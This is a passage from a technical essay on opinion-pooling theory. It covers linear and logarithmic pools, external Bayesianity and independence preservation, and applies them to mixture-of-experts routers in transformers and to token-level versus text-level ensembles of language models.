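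For continuous quantities, Koliander and colleagues show that we can drop the assumption of unanimity preservation here as well. If every expert gives an event probability zero, every expert considers it independent of itself, because 0 = 0 × 0. Pooling must preserve this independence, so the pooled probability p satisfies p = p² and is either zero or one. If it were one, the event would contain a smaller event with a pooled probability of one half. This is impossible, because every expert gives the smaller event probability zero too, so its pooled probability must also be zero or one.

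Logarithmic pools preserve more independence than linear pools. If every expert treats tomorrow's weather and tomorrow's share price as independent, each expert's joint distribution is a product of one factor for the weather and one for the price. A logarithmic pool raises these distributions to powers and multiplies them, which gives another product of the same form, so the variables are independent in the pool too. Koliander and colleagues call this factorization preservation.

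The failures come from merging. Events X and Y are independent exactly when

P(both) · P(neither) = P(X only) · P(Y only)

A logarithmic pool preserves this equation if each of the four combinations is a single outcome. Suppose instead that "both" consists of two outcomes. Expert 1 gives them probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05, expert 2 gives them 0.05 and 0.20, and each expert gives every other combination 0.25. X and Y are independent under each expert. The equally weighted logarithmic pool gives "both" about 0.21 and each other combination about 0.26, so X and Y are not independent under the pool.

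| Rule | Marginalization property | External Bayesianity | Independence preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | Yes | No | No |
| Logarithmic pool | No | Yes | Between separate variables |
| Plain product | No | No | Between separate variables |
| Dictatorship | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first three rows assume that at least two experts have influence. Dictatorship satisfies ten of the twelve axioms that Koliander and colleagues consider, and they conclude that satisfying many axioms does not make a rule useful. Dictatorship fails symmetry, which requires equal treatment of the experts, and individualwise Bayesianity, because it loses any evidence that only the other experts have.

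### Which property to give up

A designer who wants more than one expert to count has to give up either the marginalization property or both of the others. Elkin and Pettigrew argue against external Bayesianity with an example about two equally expert people, Daniel and Fang. Daniel thinks it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday's race, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. They then read in a newspaper that Sugar won. Elkin and Pettigrew think Daniel should now have more weight in the group's opinion about today's race, but external Bayesianity requires the weights to stay the same.

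If Daniel had given Sugar's win a probability of 0.8 and Fang had given it 0.2, equal weights would become responsibilities of 0.8 and 0.2. That is a large change after one race, given that we took the two to be equally expert. It is correct if a weight is the probability that the expert's distribution is the right one, as in Jacobs and Jordan's system, but harder to defend if a weight measures general skill, since one correct prediction is little evidence of skill. A mixture whose gate stores its weights and revises them properly therefore loses little by giving up external Bayesianity.

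One argument against the marginalization property is that merging outcomes discards information about how experts will respond to evidence. A commenter on *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a coin that may be fair, always land heads or always land tails. Suppose two experts both give "fair" a probability of 0.5, but expert 1 gives the rest to "always heads" and expert 2 gives it to "always tails". After the coin lands heads, expert 1's probability for "fair" falls to 1/3, while expert 2's rises to 1. If we had merged the alternatives into "not fair", the experts would have looked identical before the toss.

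The post gives the general reason. If "not A" consists of B and C, with prior probabilities p_B and p_C, and the evidence has probabilities e_B and e_C under them, its probability under "not A" is

(p_B · e_B + p_C · e_C) / (p_B + p_C)

How an update on three outcomes changes the odds of A depends on the priors, so no single update on "A or not A" can summarize it for people with different priors. The post uses this to answer Mennen's objection that logarithmic pooling gives a different result if outcomes are merged first. Mennen came to attribute the difference to the experts' different beliefs about what happens if A is false, which the calculation on merged outcomes leaves out.

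I think this explains the discrepancy, but it gives no strong reason to prefer the logarithmic pool.

A linear pool of the complete distributions keeps the same information, which remains available for later updates. The argument supports updating before merging more than it supports giving up the marginalization property.

Kyburg and Pittarelli defend independence preservation with a betting argument, which Elkin and Pettigrew endorse. They hold that a group that violates the condition will accept a set of bets on which it is certain to lose. But a pool is a single probability distribution, so a group that takes all its prices from the pool cannot be led into a certain loss. The loss requires a second source of prices. For instance, the group in the example above might buy a ticket on "both" for 0.41, the pool's probability, and sell the same ticket for 0.25 because every member considers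 the events independent.

With a few exceptions, equally weighted averaging cannot preserve every shared independence, so Wagner (2009), in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, looks for ways to preserve only the epistemically significant ones in a given profile. For example, an engineer who knows that two sensors fail independently could pool the failure probabilities for each sensor separately and multiply the results, which preserves that independence without trying to preserve accidental ones.

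### One dictator for each input

Top-one routing has all three properties in the table only while the input stays fixed. For an input x, the router selects one expert, k(x), and the system's distribution is that expert's distribution. We can then merge its outcomes or condition it on evidence without conflict. The theorem does not cover comparisons between two inputs, which may have different dictators.

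Suppose a router sends the question "Will it rain?" to expert 1, which gives rain a probability of 0.7. It sends "Will it stay dry?" to expert 2, which gives dry weather 0.5. Each expert is consistent, since expert 1 would have given dry weather 0.3 and expert 2 would have given rain 0.5. But the system's two probabilities sum to 1.2 instead of 1.

If the system bets at these probabilities, it will pay 0.70 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains and 0.50 for a ticket worth 1 if it stays dry. A bettor who sells it both tickets collects 1.20, pays out 1 whatever the weather, and keeps 0.20. If the router had swapped the questions, the answers would have been 0.50 and 0.30, and the bettor would have bought both tickets from the system instead.

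This is an extreme case of the event-dependent weights that Dietrich and List warn about. Expert 1 has a weight of one for "rain" and zero for "dry", and when weights vary between events, the pooled probabilities need not add up. Soft gates have the same fault. Let g be expert 1's weight for the first wording and h its weight for the second, and let r₁ and r₂ be the experts' probabilities for rain. The two answers then sum to

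1 + (g − h)(r₁ − r₂)

With g = 0.8 and h = 0.2, the system gives rain a probability of 0.66 and dry weather 0.46, which add up to 1.12 instead of 1. The error is largest when the wording moves all the weight from one expert to the other, as it can in top-one routing. There is no error if the experts agree.

New evidence can cause a similar problem if it becomes part of the input. In the running example, suppose the router first selects expert 1, which gives A probability 0.6. After learning that C is false, the router selects expert 2, which now gives A probability 0.25. The system's probability for A has fallen, although the evidence raised it for both experts, from 0.6 to 0.67 for expert 1 and from 0.1 to 0.25 for expert 2. Such a switch can be justified when the evidence shows that expert 2 is more reliable, but here expert 1 had assigned the evidence a higher probability.

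A designer can avoid both problems by selecting an expert once for a set of related questions and taking every answer from that expert's distribution. For the weather, the system would take the selected expert's probability of rain and subtract it from one to get the probability of dry weather. Recognizing which questions belong together is difficult because users can phrase the same question in many ways.

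### Selecting the most confident expert

Some selection rules use the experts' predictions instead of the input alone. A common measure of confidence is low entropy, where the entropy of a distribution is

H(P) = −the sum of P(y) log P(y) over all outcomes y

The entropy of an expert's distribution is zero if one outcome has all the probability and largest if all outcomes are equally likely. A rule that selects the expert with the lowest entropy returns one expert's distribution, but it is not a dictatorship, because the choice of expert depends on the experts' distributions even when the input is fixed.

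Suppose expert 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) and expert 2 gives (0.7, 0.05, 0.25). The entropies below use natural logarithms.

| Outcomes | Entropy of expert 1 | Entropy of expert 2 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.86 | 0.75 | Expert 2 |
| "A or B" and C | 0.20 | 0.56 | Expert 1 |
| A and C, after ruling out B | 0.30 | 0.58 | Expert 1 |

Expert 1 is almost certain that A or B will happen but unsure which. With three outcomes, the rule selects expert 2 and gives "A or B" a probability of 0.75. If we merge A and B first, it selects expert 1 and gives the same event 0.95, so the rule lacks the marginalization property. It is not externally Bayesian either. If evidence rules out B, updating both experts before selecting one gives A a probability of 0.91, while selecting first and then updating gives 0.74. Choosing the expert with the highest single probability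 makes the same selections in all three cases.

Selection by confidence always returns one expert's distribution, so it preserves any independence that all the experts agree on. It also treats the experts symmetrically. Koliander and colleagues note that weights may depend on the profile without violating symmetry if the rule for setting them treats every expert the same way.

A selection rule can be externally Bayesian without being a dictatorship. For example, a rule could select expert 1 if the ratio P₁(y)/P₂(y) is highest for outcome A, and expert 2 otherwise. This is a special case of the profile-dependent weights that Dietrich and List describe, because a shared update never changes the selection unless it excludes an outcome. This odd rule shows that external Bayesianity and independence preservation can coexist without a dictator, at least for evidence that excludes no outcomes. Only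 the marginalization property conflicts with each of them.

Selection by confidence also requires running every expert before comparing them, so it loses the computational savings of top-one routing. It also favors overconfident experts, since a badly calibrated network that gives its first choice a probability of 0.99 on every input will usually win. An engineer can find out which kind of router a system has by changing an unselected expert's prediction while keeping the input fixed. If the router uses only the input, the system's answer will never change.

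### Low temperatures and routing boundaries

Top-one routing is the limit of a softmax gate as its temperature falls to zero. The temperature T is a positive number that divides the scores:

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / (exp(s₁/T) + … + exp(sₙ/T))

For two experts, the ratio of the weights is g₁/g₂ = exp((s₁ − s₂)/T). As T approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit if expert 1 has the higher score and shrinks to zero if expert 2 does. A score lead of 1.39 gives expert 1 a weight of 0.8 at T = 1 and has the following effects in the running example.

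| Temperature | Weight of expert 1 | A in the linear pool | A in the logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.500 | 0.350 | 0.310 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.486 |
| 0.5 | 0.941 | 0.571 | 0.568 |
| 0.25 | 0.996 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Limit at zero | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

The choice between averaging and multiplying thus matters less as the temperature falls. Random dictatorship also becomes ordinary dictatorship, because almost every draw selects the same expert.

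Exact ties for the highest score are the exception. Tied experts get equal weights at every positive temperature, so the limit is an equal mixture of them, whereas a top-one router has to pick one by some further rule. The inputs where these ties occur form the routing boundaries, and when the input crosses one, the prediction jumps from one expert's distribution to another's.

Suppose the input is a single number x, the difference in scores is s₁ − s₂ = 2 − 2x, and the experts' predictions are the same as in the running example. Under top-one routing, the probability of A drops from 0.6 to 0.1 as x rises past the boundary at x = 1. With a soft mixture at T = 1, moving x from 0.9 to 1.1 lowers the probability of A by only 0.05, from about 0.37 to 0.33. At T = 0.1, the same move lowers it by 0.38. The jump under top-one routing equals the difference between the two experts' predictions at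 the boundary, so there is no jump if they agree there.

Lowering the temperature therefore reduces one kind of inconsistency and increases another. In the running example, with a lead of 1.39 for expert 1, the difference between pooling first and updating first falls from 0.042 at T = 1 to 0.001 at T = 0.25. But in the weather example, if the top expert under each wording has the same lead, the bettor's guaranteed profit rises from 0.12 to 0.20.

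## Expert layers inside transformers

In current language models, "mixture of experts" usually means a layer inside the network rather than a way of combining finished predictions. The layer's gate weights vectors of hidden activations, so the layer is not a linear pool, although its formula looks like one.

### What the layer computes

A transformer, the design behind most language models, splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a hidden vector for each. In every layer, an attention step adds information from other tokens to this vector, and then a feed-forward block, a small network that processes one token at a time, adds its own output. After the last layer, a readout matrix converts the vector into a logit for each possible next token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

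A mixture-of-experts layer has many feed-forward blocks instead of one, and a gate, which engineers call the router, selects a few of them for each token. If u is the hidden vector after the attention step and Eᵢ(u) is the output of block i, the new hidden vector is

h = u + g₁E₁(u) + … + gₙEₙ(u)

Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, requires the gating weights to be non-negative and sum to one, with at most k of them above zero. According to *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), the standard router in open-weight models computes all its scores with a single linear map of the hidden vector.

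The weights thus meet the conditions on pooling weights, but the outputs are not distributions. A block's output vector can have negative entries, its entries have no fixed sum, and no single entry corresponds to an outcome. These expert blocks are therefore not experts in the sense of pooling theory. A gate of the kind that many language models now use can still form a linear pool if the experts output distributions. In *Rethinking Multinomial Logistic Mixture of Experts with Sigmoid Gating Function*, Pham, Cao and colleagues (2026) apply such a gate to classifiers that each end in their own softmax. For a fixed input, that system is exactly a linear pool.

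The computation also does not mark off the blocks as separate sources of opinion. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) shows that the layer equals one wide feed-forward network. Each block multiplies its internal activations by an output matrix. Placing these matrices side by side, and scaling each block's activations by its gate weight, gives the same result in one step. In the wide network, the router sets most activations to zero and scales the rest. Treating a block as an agent with beliefs requires a further rule for deriving a belief from a vector.

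### The last layer as a product

The readout matrix provides such a rule, and in the last layer the rule is exact. Ignore normalization for the moment, and let z(y, v) be the logit that the readout matrix gives token y for a vector v. The readout is linear, so the logits add up in the same way as the vectors:

z(y, h) = z(y, u) + g₁z(y, E₁(u)) + … + gₙz(y, Eₙ(u))

Let P₀ be the softmax of the logits for u alone, and Pᵢ the softmax of the logits for Eᵢ(u) alone. Exponentiating turns the sum into a product, and the rescaling constants cancel as they did for averaged logits:

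P(y) = c · P₀(y) · P₁(y)^g₁ · … · Pₙ(y)^gₙ

The prediction is a product with one factor for the incoming hidden vector and one for each selected block. Suppose the two blocks have the running example's distributions, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), with equal weights, and the incoming vector gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The product gives about 0.47, 0.29 and 0.24. The two blocks alone would have made B the most likely, but the incoming vector gives A enough of a lead to stay first.

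The incoming vector has exponent one and the gate weights sum to one, so the exponents total two, whereas external Bayesianity requires a total of one. Suppose new evidence is twice as probable under A as under B or C. Updating the prediction gives A a probability of 0.64, while updating all three factors before combining them gives 0.78. Unanimity also fails, because if all three factors were (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), the prediction would give A 0.67 rather than 0.5.

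These failures look less serious if the Pᵢ are treated as corrections rather than beliefs. A block whose output raises every logit equally has a uniform Pᵢ and leaves the prediction unchanged. In this respect the Pᵢ behave like likelihood functions applied to a prior P₀, and the exponents on likelihood functions need not sum to one.

### A second way to group the factors

The same prediction is also a logarithmic pool in the strict sense. Because the gate weights sum to one, the incoming vector can be divided among the blocks:

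h = g₁[u + E₁(u)] + … + gₙ[u + Eₙ(u)]

Let Qᵢ be the distribution that the readout gives for u + Eᵢ(u). The prediction is then c · Q₁(y)^g₁ · … · Qₙ(y)^gₙ, with exponents that sum to one.

| Distribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming vector alone, P₀ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Block 1 alone, P₁ | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Block 2 alone, P₂ | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Incoming vector plus block 1, Q₁ | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
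| Incoming vector plus block 2, Q₂ | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Prediction, from either grouping | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

So with fixed weights the last layer is externally Bayesian as a pool of Q₁ and Q₂, though not as a pool of P₀, P₁ and P₂. It is also more reasonable to treat the Qᵢ as opinions, since Qᵢ is what the model would predict if the router gave block i all the weight. But they are not independent, because each includes everything the earlier layers computed. The weights also don't normally stay fixed, because evidence normally reaches a language model as more text, which changes the hidden vector and therefore the gate weights.

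### Normalization before the readout

Most current models normalize the final hidden vector before the readout. Root-mean-square normalization divides the vector by s, the square root of the average of its squared entries, and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. The constants are the same for every input, so they can be absorbed into the readout matrix. Dividing by s divides every logit by s, and the prediction becomes

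P(y) = c · [P₀(y) · P₁(y)^g₁ · … · Pₙ(y)^gₙ]^(1/s)

For a given input, normalization therefore only rescales the exponents, which now sum to 2/s. It works like a temperature, so it never changes which token is most probable. With s = 2, the prediction in the example flattens to (0.40, 0.31, 0.28). The exponents sum to one in this case, but s varies with the input.

The second grouping is slightly inexact. If the model gave block i all the weight, it would divide u + Eᵢ(u) by that vector's own root mean square, sᵢ. With this normalization in each Qᵢ, the exponents are gᵢsᵢ/s, which sum to at least one, and to exactly one only if all the vectors with positive weight point in the same direction. For two equally weighted vectors of the same length whose directions have a cosine of 0.8, the total is about 1.05. The exponents also depend on the vectors, so replacing one block would change the exponents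 of all the others, which doesn't happen in a pooling function with fixed weights.

### Blocks in earlier layers

The derivation holds only if everything after the expert layer is linear, apart from the final normalization and softmax. Blocks in earlier layers fail this condition because later layers apply nonlinear functions to the sum of their outputs.

Suppose a unit in a later layer reads a number x from the hidden vector, outputs x − 1 if that is positive and zero otherwise, and adds its output to the logit of A. Without the two expert blocks x is zero, and each block adds 1 to it. With only one block, x is 1 and the unit still outputs zero, but with both, x is 2 and the unit outputs 1, which multiplies the odds of A by about 2.7. A product of one factor per block can't reproduce this, because if each factor alone leaves the odds of A unchanged, so does their product.

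An early block can also change the scores in later routers and so determine which other blocks run. Its output still reaches the readout directly, because an ordinary transformer only adds to the hidden vector. This direct part is still a factor in the product, but the indirect effects are not.

### Top-k selection and sigmoid gates

In top-k selection, the router keeps the k blocks with the highest scores and gives the others a weight of zero. An exponent of zero turns a factor into one, so an unselected block has no effect on the product and no veto. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) describes a typical procedure for a layer with 16 blocks. The router applies a softmax to all the scores, keeps the two largest results and divides each by their sum. If the two largest are 0.4 and 0.3, the final weights are 0.57 and 0.43. A softmax over the two selected scores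 alone would give the same weights.

He et al. contrast the smooth average of a full softmax gate with top-k selection, whose set of active experts changes from one region of inputs to another. When the highest-scoring rejected expert overtakes the lowest-scoring selected one, its output vector replaces the other's in the sum. If the router selects by gate weight and the weights sum to one, the weight that moves from one expert to the other is at most 1/k.

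Many recent models compute the weights with a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−s)), which maps each score to a number between zero and one independently of the other scores. Under a softmax, a higher weight for one block always lowers the others. The following table compares the gates for scores of 2 and 1. The last two rows use √log(1 + exp(s)), which DeepSeek-V4, discussed below, uses instead of the sigmoid.

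| Gate | Block 1 | Block 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 0.88 | 0.73 | 1.61 |
| Sigmoid, divided by the total | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 |
| √log(1 + exp(s)) | 1.46 | 1.15 | 2.60 |
| √log(1 + exp(s)), divided by the total | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1 |

If the weights sum to some G other than one, the exponents in the first grouping sum to 1 + G. In the second grouping, the incoming vector becomes an extra member of the pool with exponent 1 − G. That exponent is −0.61 for the plain sigmoid gate in the table, so the extra factor lowers a token's pooled probability more when the incoming vector alone gave that token a higher probability.

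The size of G has little meaning by itself because only the products gᵢEᵢ(u) affect the prediction, and doubling every weight while halving every output vector leaves those products unchanged. But it matters whether G varies between tokens. An unnormalized sigmoid gate can reduce the weights of all the blocks for a token that none of them helps with, which a gate with a fixed total cannot do.

Sigmoid gates also respond differently to temperature. As the temperature falls, a softmax gate approaches top-one routing, while a normalized sigmoid gate approaches equal weights if both scores are positive, because both sigmoids approach one. At a temperature of 0.1, scores of 2 and 1 give block 1 a weight of more than 0.999 under the softmax and 0.50 under the normalized sigmoid.

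### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4

The open-weight model families Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 show how far current designs have moved from the simple formula. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to *Kimi K3* (2026). Its successor, K3.1 Pro, is the same model with further training (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Raschka (2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*) put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on December 3, 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. DeepSeek-V4 comes in Pro and Flash versions (DeepSeek-AI, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4*).

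| Model | Expert blocks per layer | Selected per token | Always active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 256 | 6 | 1 |

Shared experts, the blocks that are always active, have no gate weight. In the last-layer product, they can count as part of the incoming vector.

*GC-MoE K3* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the full formula for K3's expert layer. The router computes a sigmoid score for each of the 896 blocks, adds that block's correction bias, and selects the 16 blocks with the highest totals. To get the weights, it divides the selected blocks' sigmoid scores, without the biases, by their sum. The selected blocks work on a compressed vector of 3,584 numbers. The layer adds up their weighted outputs, applies root-mean-square normalization, expands the result to the full 7,168 numbers and adds the shared experts' output.

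The correction bias spreads the work more evenly over the blocks, but it can exclude a block that the router scores highly. Suppose three blocks have sigmoid scores of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.65, and only the second has a bias, of −0.10. Its score for selection falls to 0.60, so a layer that selects two blocks takes the first and third. Their weights, 0.55 and 0.45, are calculated from the unbiased scores. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that also uses biases only for selection, but has no shared experts.

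The normalization inside K3's layer makes the total of the gate weights irrelevant, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying all 16 weights by ten would multiply the sum by ten, and the normalization would divide out that factor. The weights set only the proportions among the selected blocks, and learned parameters set the overall strength of their contribution.

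In DeepSeek-V4, the first three expert layers select blocks using a fixed hash function of the token's identity, so the same token goes to the same blocks regardless of the surrounding text.

Both families also replace the plain addition that the last-layer derivation starts from. K3 uses "attention residuals" to combine the outputs of groups of layers with computed weights. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that K3 divides its 93 layers into eight groups and weighs at most nine vectors against one another, including at the final output. DeepSeek-V4 keeps four parallel copies of the hidden vector and mixes them at every layer with input-dependent coefficients. If the final step is still a weighted sum, the prediction for a given input is still a product of factors, but the incoming vector's factor no longer has an exponent of one.

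### Reading predictions from the top block

If one block dominated each layer, top-one routing would be a good approximation even for models that select several. *MoE Lens* (Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested this on DeepSeekMoE, an older model that has two shared experts and 64 routed blocks per layer and selects six of the routed blocks. The paper used the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalization and readout to an earlier layer's hidden vector to show roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there.

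At each of 27 layers, Chaudhari and colleagues compared the incoming hidden vector plus the output of the block with the highest weight to the incoming vector plus the weighted outputs of all six blocks. The two sums led to nearly the same next-token predictions, and their cosine similarity, which is one for vectors that point in the same direction, reached 0.95 in some layers. They also ran the model with only one routed block per layer on English text, French text and computer code. Perplexity rose by about 5%, which means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual next tokens fell by about 5%.

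The cosine similarities are weaker evidence than they seem, because both vectors contain the same incoming vector. Suppose the incoming vector has length 10, and each sum adds a different contribution of length 2.3, at right angles to the incoming vector and to the other contribution. The cosine similarity between the contributions is 0, but between the sums it is 100/105.29, or about 0.95. Similarity between logit lens predictions is weak evidence for the same reason. A comparison with the incoming vector alone would show how much the top block adds.

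The perplexity result is more informative because it comes from removing blocks and running the rest of the model. It suggests that the five lower-ranked blocks add little to the predictions of this model once it is trained. But it does not show that one block's opinion replaces the others', since the shared experts and the attention steps still contribute at every layer, and each of the 27 routers selects blocks separately. If the last layer selects one block k with weight one, the prediction is Qₖ, so that block is a dictator among the Qᵢ, but it determines only the last addition to a vector that many other blocks helped to build.

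Training with only one active block per layer appears to hurt performance more than the perplexity result suggests. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) compared over 2,000 training runs with up to 6.6 billion parameters. They kept the computation per token equal within each comparison, so models with fewer active blocks had larger ones. Larger blocks generally helped when the total number of blocks stayed the same, but performance fell when the number of active blocks went from two to one. They suggest that with a single active block, each token adjusts the router's scores for that block only, so the router isn't trained on direct comparisons between blocks. If so, the additional active blocks may matter more for training the router than for the final prediction.

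## Pooling token by token and over whole texts

A language model assigns probabilities to whole texts, but it writes one token at a time. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it:

P(text) = P(first token) · P(second token | first token) · P(third token | first two tokens) · …

An engineer can pool several models at two levels. A text-level pool treats each complete text as one outcome and combines the models' probabilities for it. A token-level pool combines the models' next-token distributions, draws a token from the result, adds it to every model's input and repeats. Most systems work at the token level, as Chan and colleagues note, because there are too many possible texts to list. The two levels generally give different distributions over texts, whether the system averages or multiplies.

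### Averaging with fixed weights

Suppose model 1 always writes "aa", model 2 always writes "bb", and each has a weight of one half. A linear pool over texts gives each of these texts probability 0.5. A token-level pool with fixed weights gives "a" and "b" probability 0.5 each at both tokens, so half the time it produces "ab" or "ba", which neither model would write.

| Text | Model 1 | Model 2 | Text-level linear pool | Token-level, fixed weights | Token-level, responsibilities |
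|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| ab | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| ba | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| bb | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The fixed-weight system in effect draws a model separately for each token, while the text-level pool draws one model for the whole text. The problem grows with length. If the models wrote ten letters instead of two, only about 0.2% of the fixed-weight system's texts could have come from one model alone.

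Once the system has written "a", model 2 has to continue a text that it would never have started. (Its distribution over texts does not determine what follows "a", but a real network always outputs something, and the table assumes that it outputs "b".) *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) gives this problem as a reason to multiply next-token distributions rather than average them, since a token drawn from an average may have low probability under most of the models.

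A system that averages token by token can match the text-level pool, without switching to multiplication, if it uses the models' responsibilities as weights. After the first "a", model 1's responsibility is 1 and model 2's is 0, so the system always continues with "a". This is the general result for linear pools, with the text so far as the evidence. It also works if each model writes its more likely letter only 90% of the time. Model 1's responsibility after one "a" is then 0.9, and the next letter is "a" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The system writes "aa" with probability 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41, and the text-level pool gives the same probability, (0.81 + 0.01)/2.

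The same rule applies to a single model that learns from mixed data. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) considers training texts from several problem-solving strategies. The ideal next-token prediction is a mixture of the strategies' predictions, weighted by each strategy's probability given the text so far. It relies on one strategy only when the others would almost never have produced that text.

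Responsibilities also limit how much a mixture can lose by including bad models. A text-level linear pool gives any text at least wᵢ times the probability that model i gives it. With eight equally weighted models, the pool's probability for a text is at least one eighth of the best model's, however long the text is. Over 1,024 tokens, this makes the pool's perplexity at most 0.2% higher than the best model's. With fixed weights, the pool could lose a factor of eight at every token.

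### Branch-Train-Merge and its successors

In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) trained one language model on a mixed corpus, copied it, and trained each copy separately on one domain, such as legal or scientific text. To predict the next token, their system averages the copies' distributions, weighting each copy by its responsibility, which is the probability that the text so far came from that copy's domain. The starting weights come from 100 sequences of development text and stay fixed during testing, so over each sequence the system is exactly a text-level linear pool.

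An ensemble of eight copies with 1.3 billion parameters each had an average perplexity of 14.6 over 16 domains, compared with 16.3 for a single 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with the same amount of computation. The ensemble has about eight times as many parameters, so it takes more computation to run. Li and colleagues found that most copies have almost no weight for a given text, and suggest running only the few with the most weight. The ensemble would then match the text-level pool only approximately. Ensembles trained on random splits of the data performed poorly, probably because the text so far then gives little evidence about which copy suits it, so the responsibilities hardly change.

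*HDEE* (Ersoy, Kolehmainen and Andrade, 2025), a successor that used the same formula, shows how strongly the weights can concentrate. It got its best results with equal starting weights. The paper compared ensembles of three small models, some of which varied either the models' sizes or their amounts of training with the difficulty of the domains. The unequal ensembles had the lowest perplexity, or tied for it, in 20 of 21 domains. All the ensembles in one size class used the same model for Wikipedia articles, and their perplexities on every Wikipedia domain were identical to the first decimal place (68.8 on history, for example). The other two models differed between ensembles but had too little responsibility to affect the result, so the mixture was almost dictatorial on these texts.

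*FlexOlmo* (2025) includes a Branch-Train-Merge baseline that uses a different pool from the original method. The baseline applies a softmax to the models' losses on the test example to get a weight for each model, then combines the models' logits with these weights at each token. This is a token-level logarithmic pool, so it does not reproduce a mixture over texts even if the weights are exactly the responsibilities.

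Maschan, Qu and Liu (2026), in *Decentralized Autoregressive Generation*, argue that training separate models on separate clusters of data is equivalent to training one model on everything. Their proof writes the step from one partial text to the next as a linear combination of the clusters' steps. It uses a formula that weights each possible training text by its probability given the partial text, and a cluster's responsibility is the sum of the weights of its texts. The equivalence should therefore hold only if the router weights the models by these responsibilities at every token. The routers described in the paper select one or a few models that look relevant to the input, so their weights may differ from the responsibilities. The paper's ensembles still performed about as well as centrally trained models at answering questions about images.

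Other work in this line has moved away from pooling predictions. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) reviews methods, including FlexOlmo's, that combine separately trained experts in one network with a learned router. Such a network mixes hidden vectors, so it is not a linear pool, either token by token or over whole texts.

The choice of level may matter less when the models are very similar, because no text then changes the responsibilities much. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) compared combining several versions of a model token by token and over whole texts, and found similar results in some settings.

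### Multiplying and later disagreement

For products, suppose two models both give "a" and "b" probability 0.5 as the first token. After "a", model 1 gives "a" and "b" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and model 2 gives them 0.1 and 0.9. After "b", both models give each token 0.5. The equally weighted logarithmic pool over two-token texts multiplies the two models' probabilities for each text, takes the square root, and divides by the sum of these square roots, which is 0.8.

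| Text | Model 1 | Model 2 | Square root of product | Text-level pool | Token-level pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| ab | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| ba | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| bb | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |

The text-level pool starts with "a" with probability 0.375, and the token-level pool with probability 0.5. They differ because the marginalization property fails here too. The first token's distribution comes from merging all texts that begin with the same token. A token-level pool merges before it pools, so the models' disagreement about what follows "a" has no effect on the first token. In a text-level pool, that disagreement lowers the probability of "a", just as splitting "cat" into breeds lowered the pooled probability of cats.

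Let u be the text so far and y a possible next token. The text-level pool gives y the probability

P(y | u) = c · P₁(y | u)^w₁ · … · Pₙ(y | u)^wₙ · Z(u, y)

where Z(u, y) is the sum, over all continuations v, of

P₁(v | u, y)^w₁ · … · Pₙ(v | u, y)^wₙ

Without the factor Z, this would be the token-level pool. Z is 1 if the models agree on everything that could follow y, and smaller if they disagree. In the example, Z is 2 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6 after "a" and 1 after "b", so the odds of "a" against "b" are 0.6 to 1, and the probability of "a" is 0.375.

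A linear pool needs no such factor. It has the marginalization property, so disagreement about later tokens does not affect the next one, and its weights only need to be updated from the text so far. A logarithmic pool has external Bayesianity, so its weights can stay fixed whatever has been written, but it must account for disagreement about later tokens. Only a dictatorship needs neither correction, and it must use the same model for the whole text. A top-one router that chooses again at every token can write "ab" in the first example by sending the first token to model 1 and the second to model 2.

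Looking ahead takes a lot of computation, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ continuations of ten tokens each. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* proposes training "twist functions", which estimate the expected future value of a partial text. Such a function could be used in place of Z.

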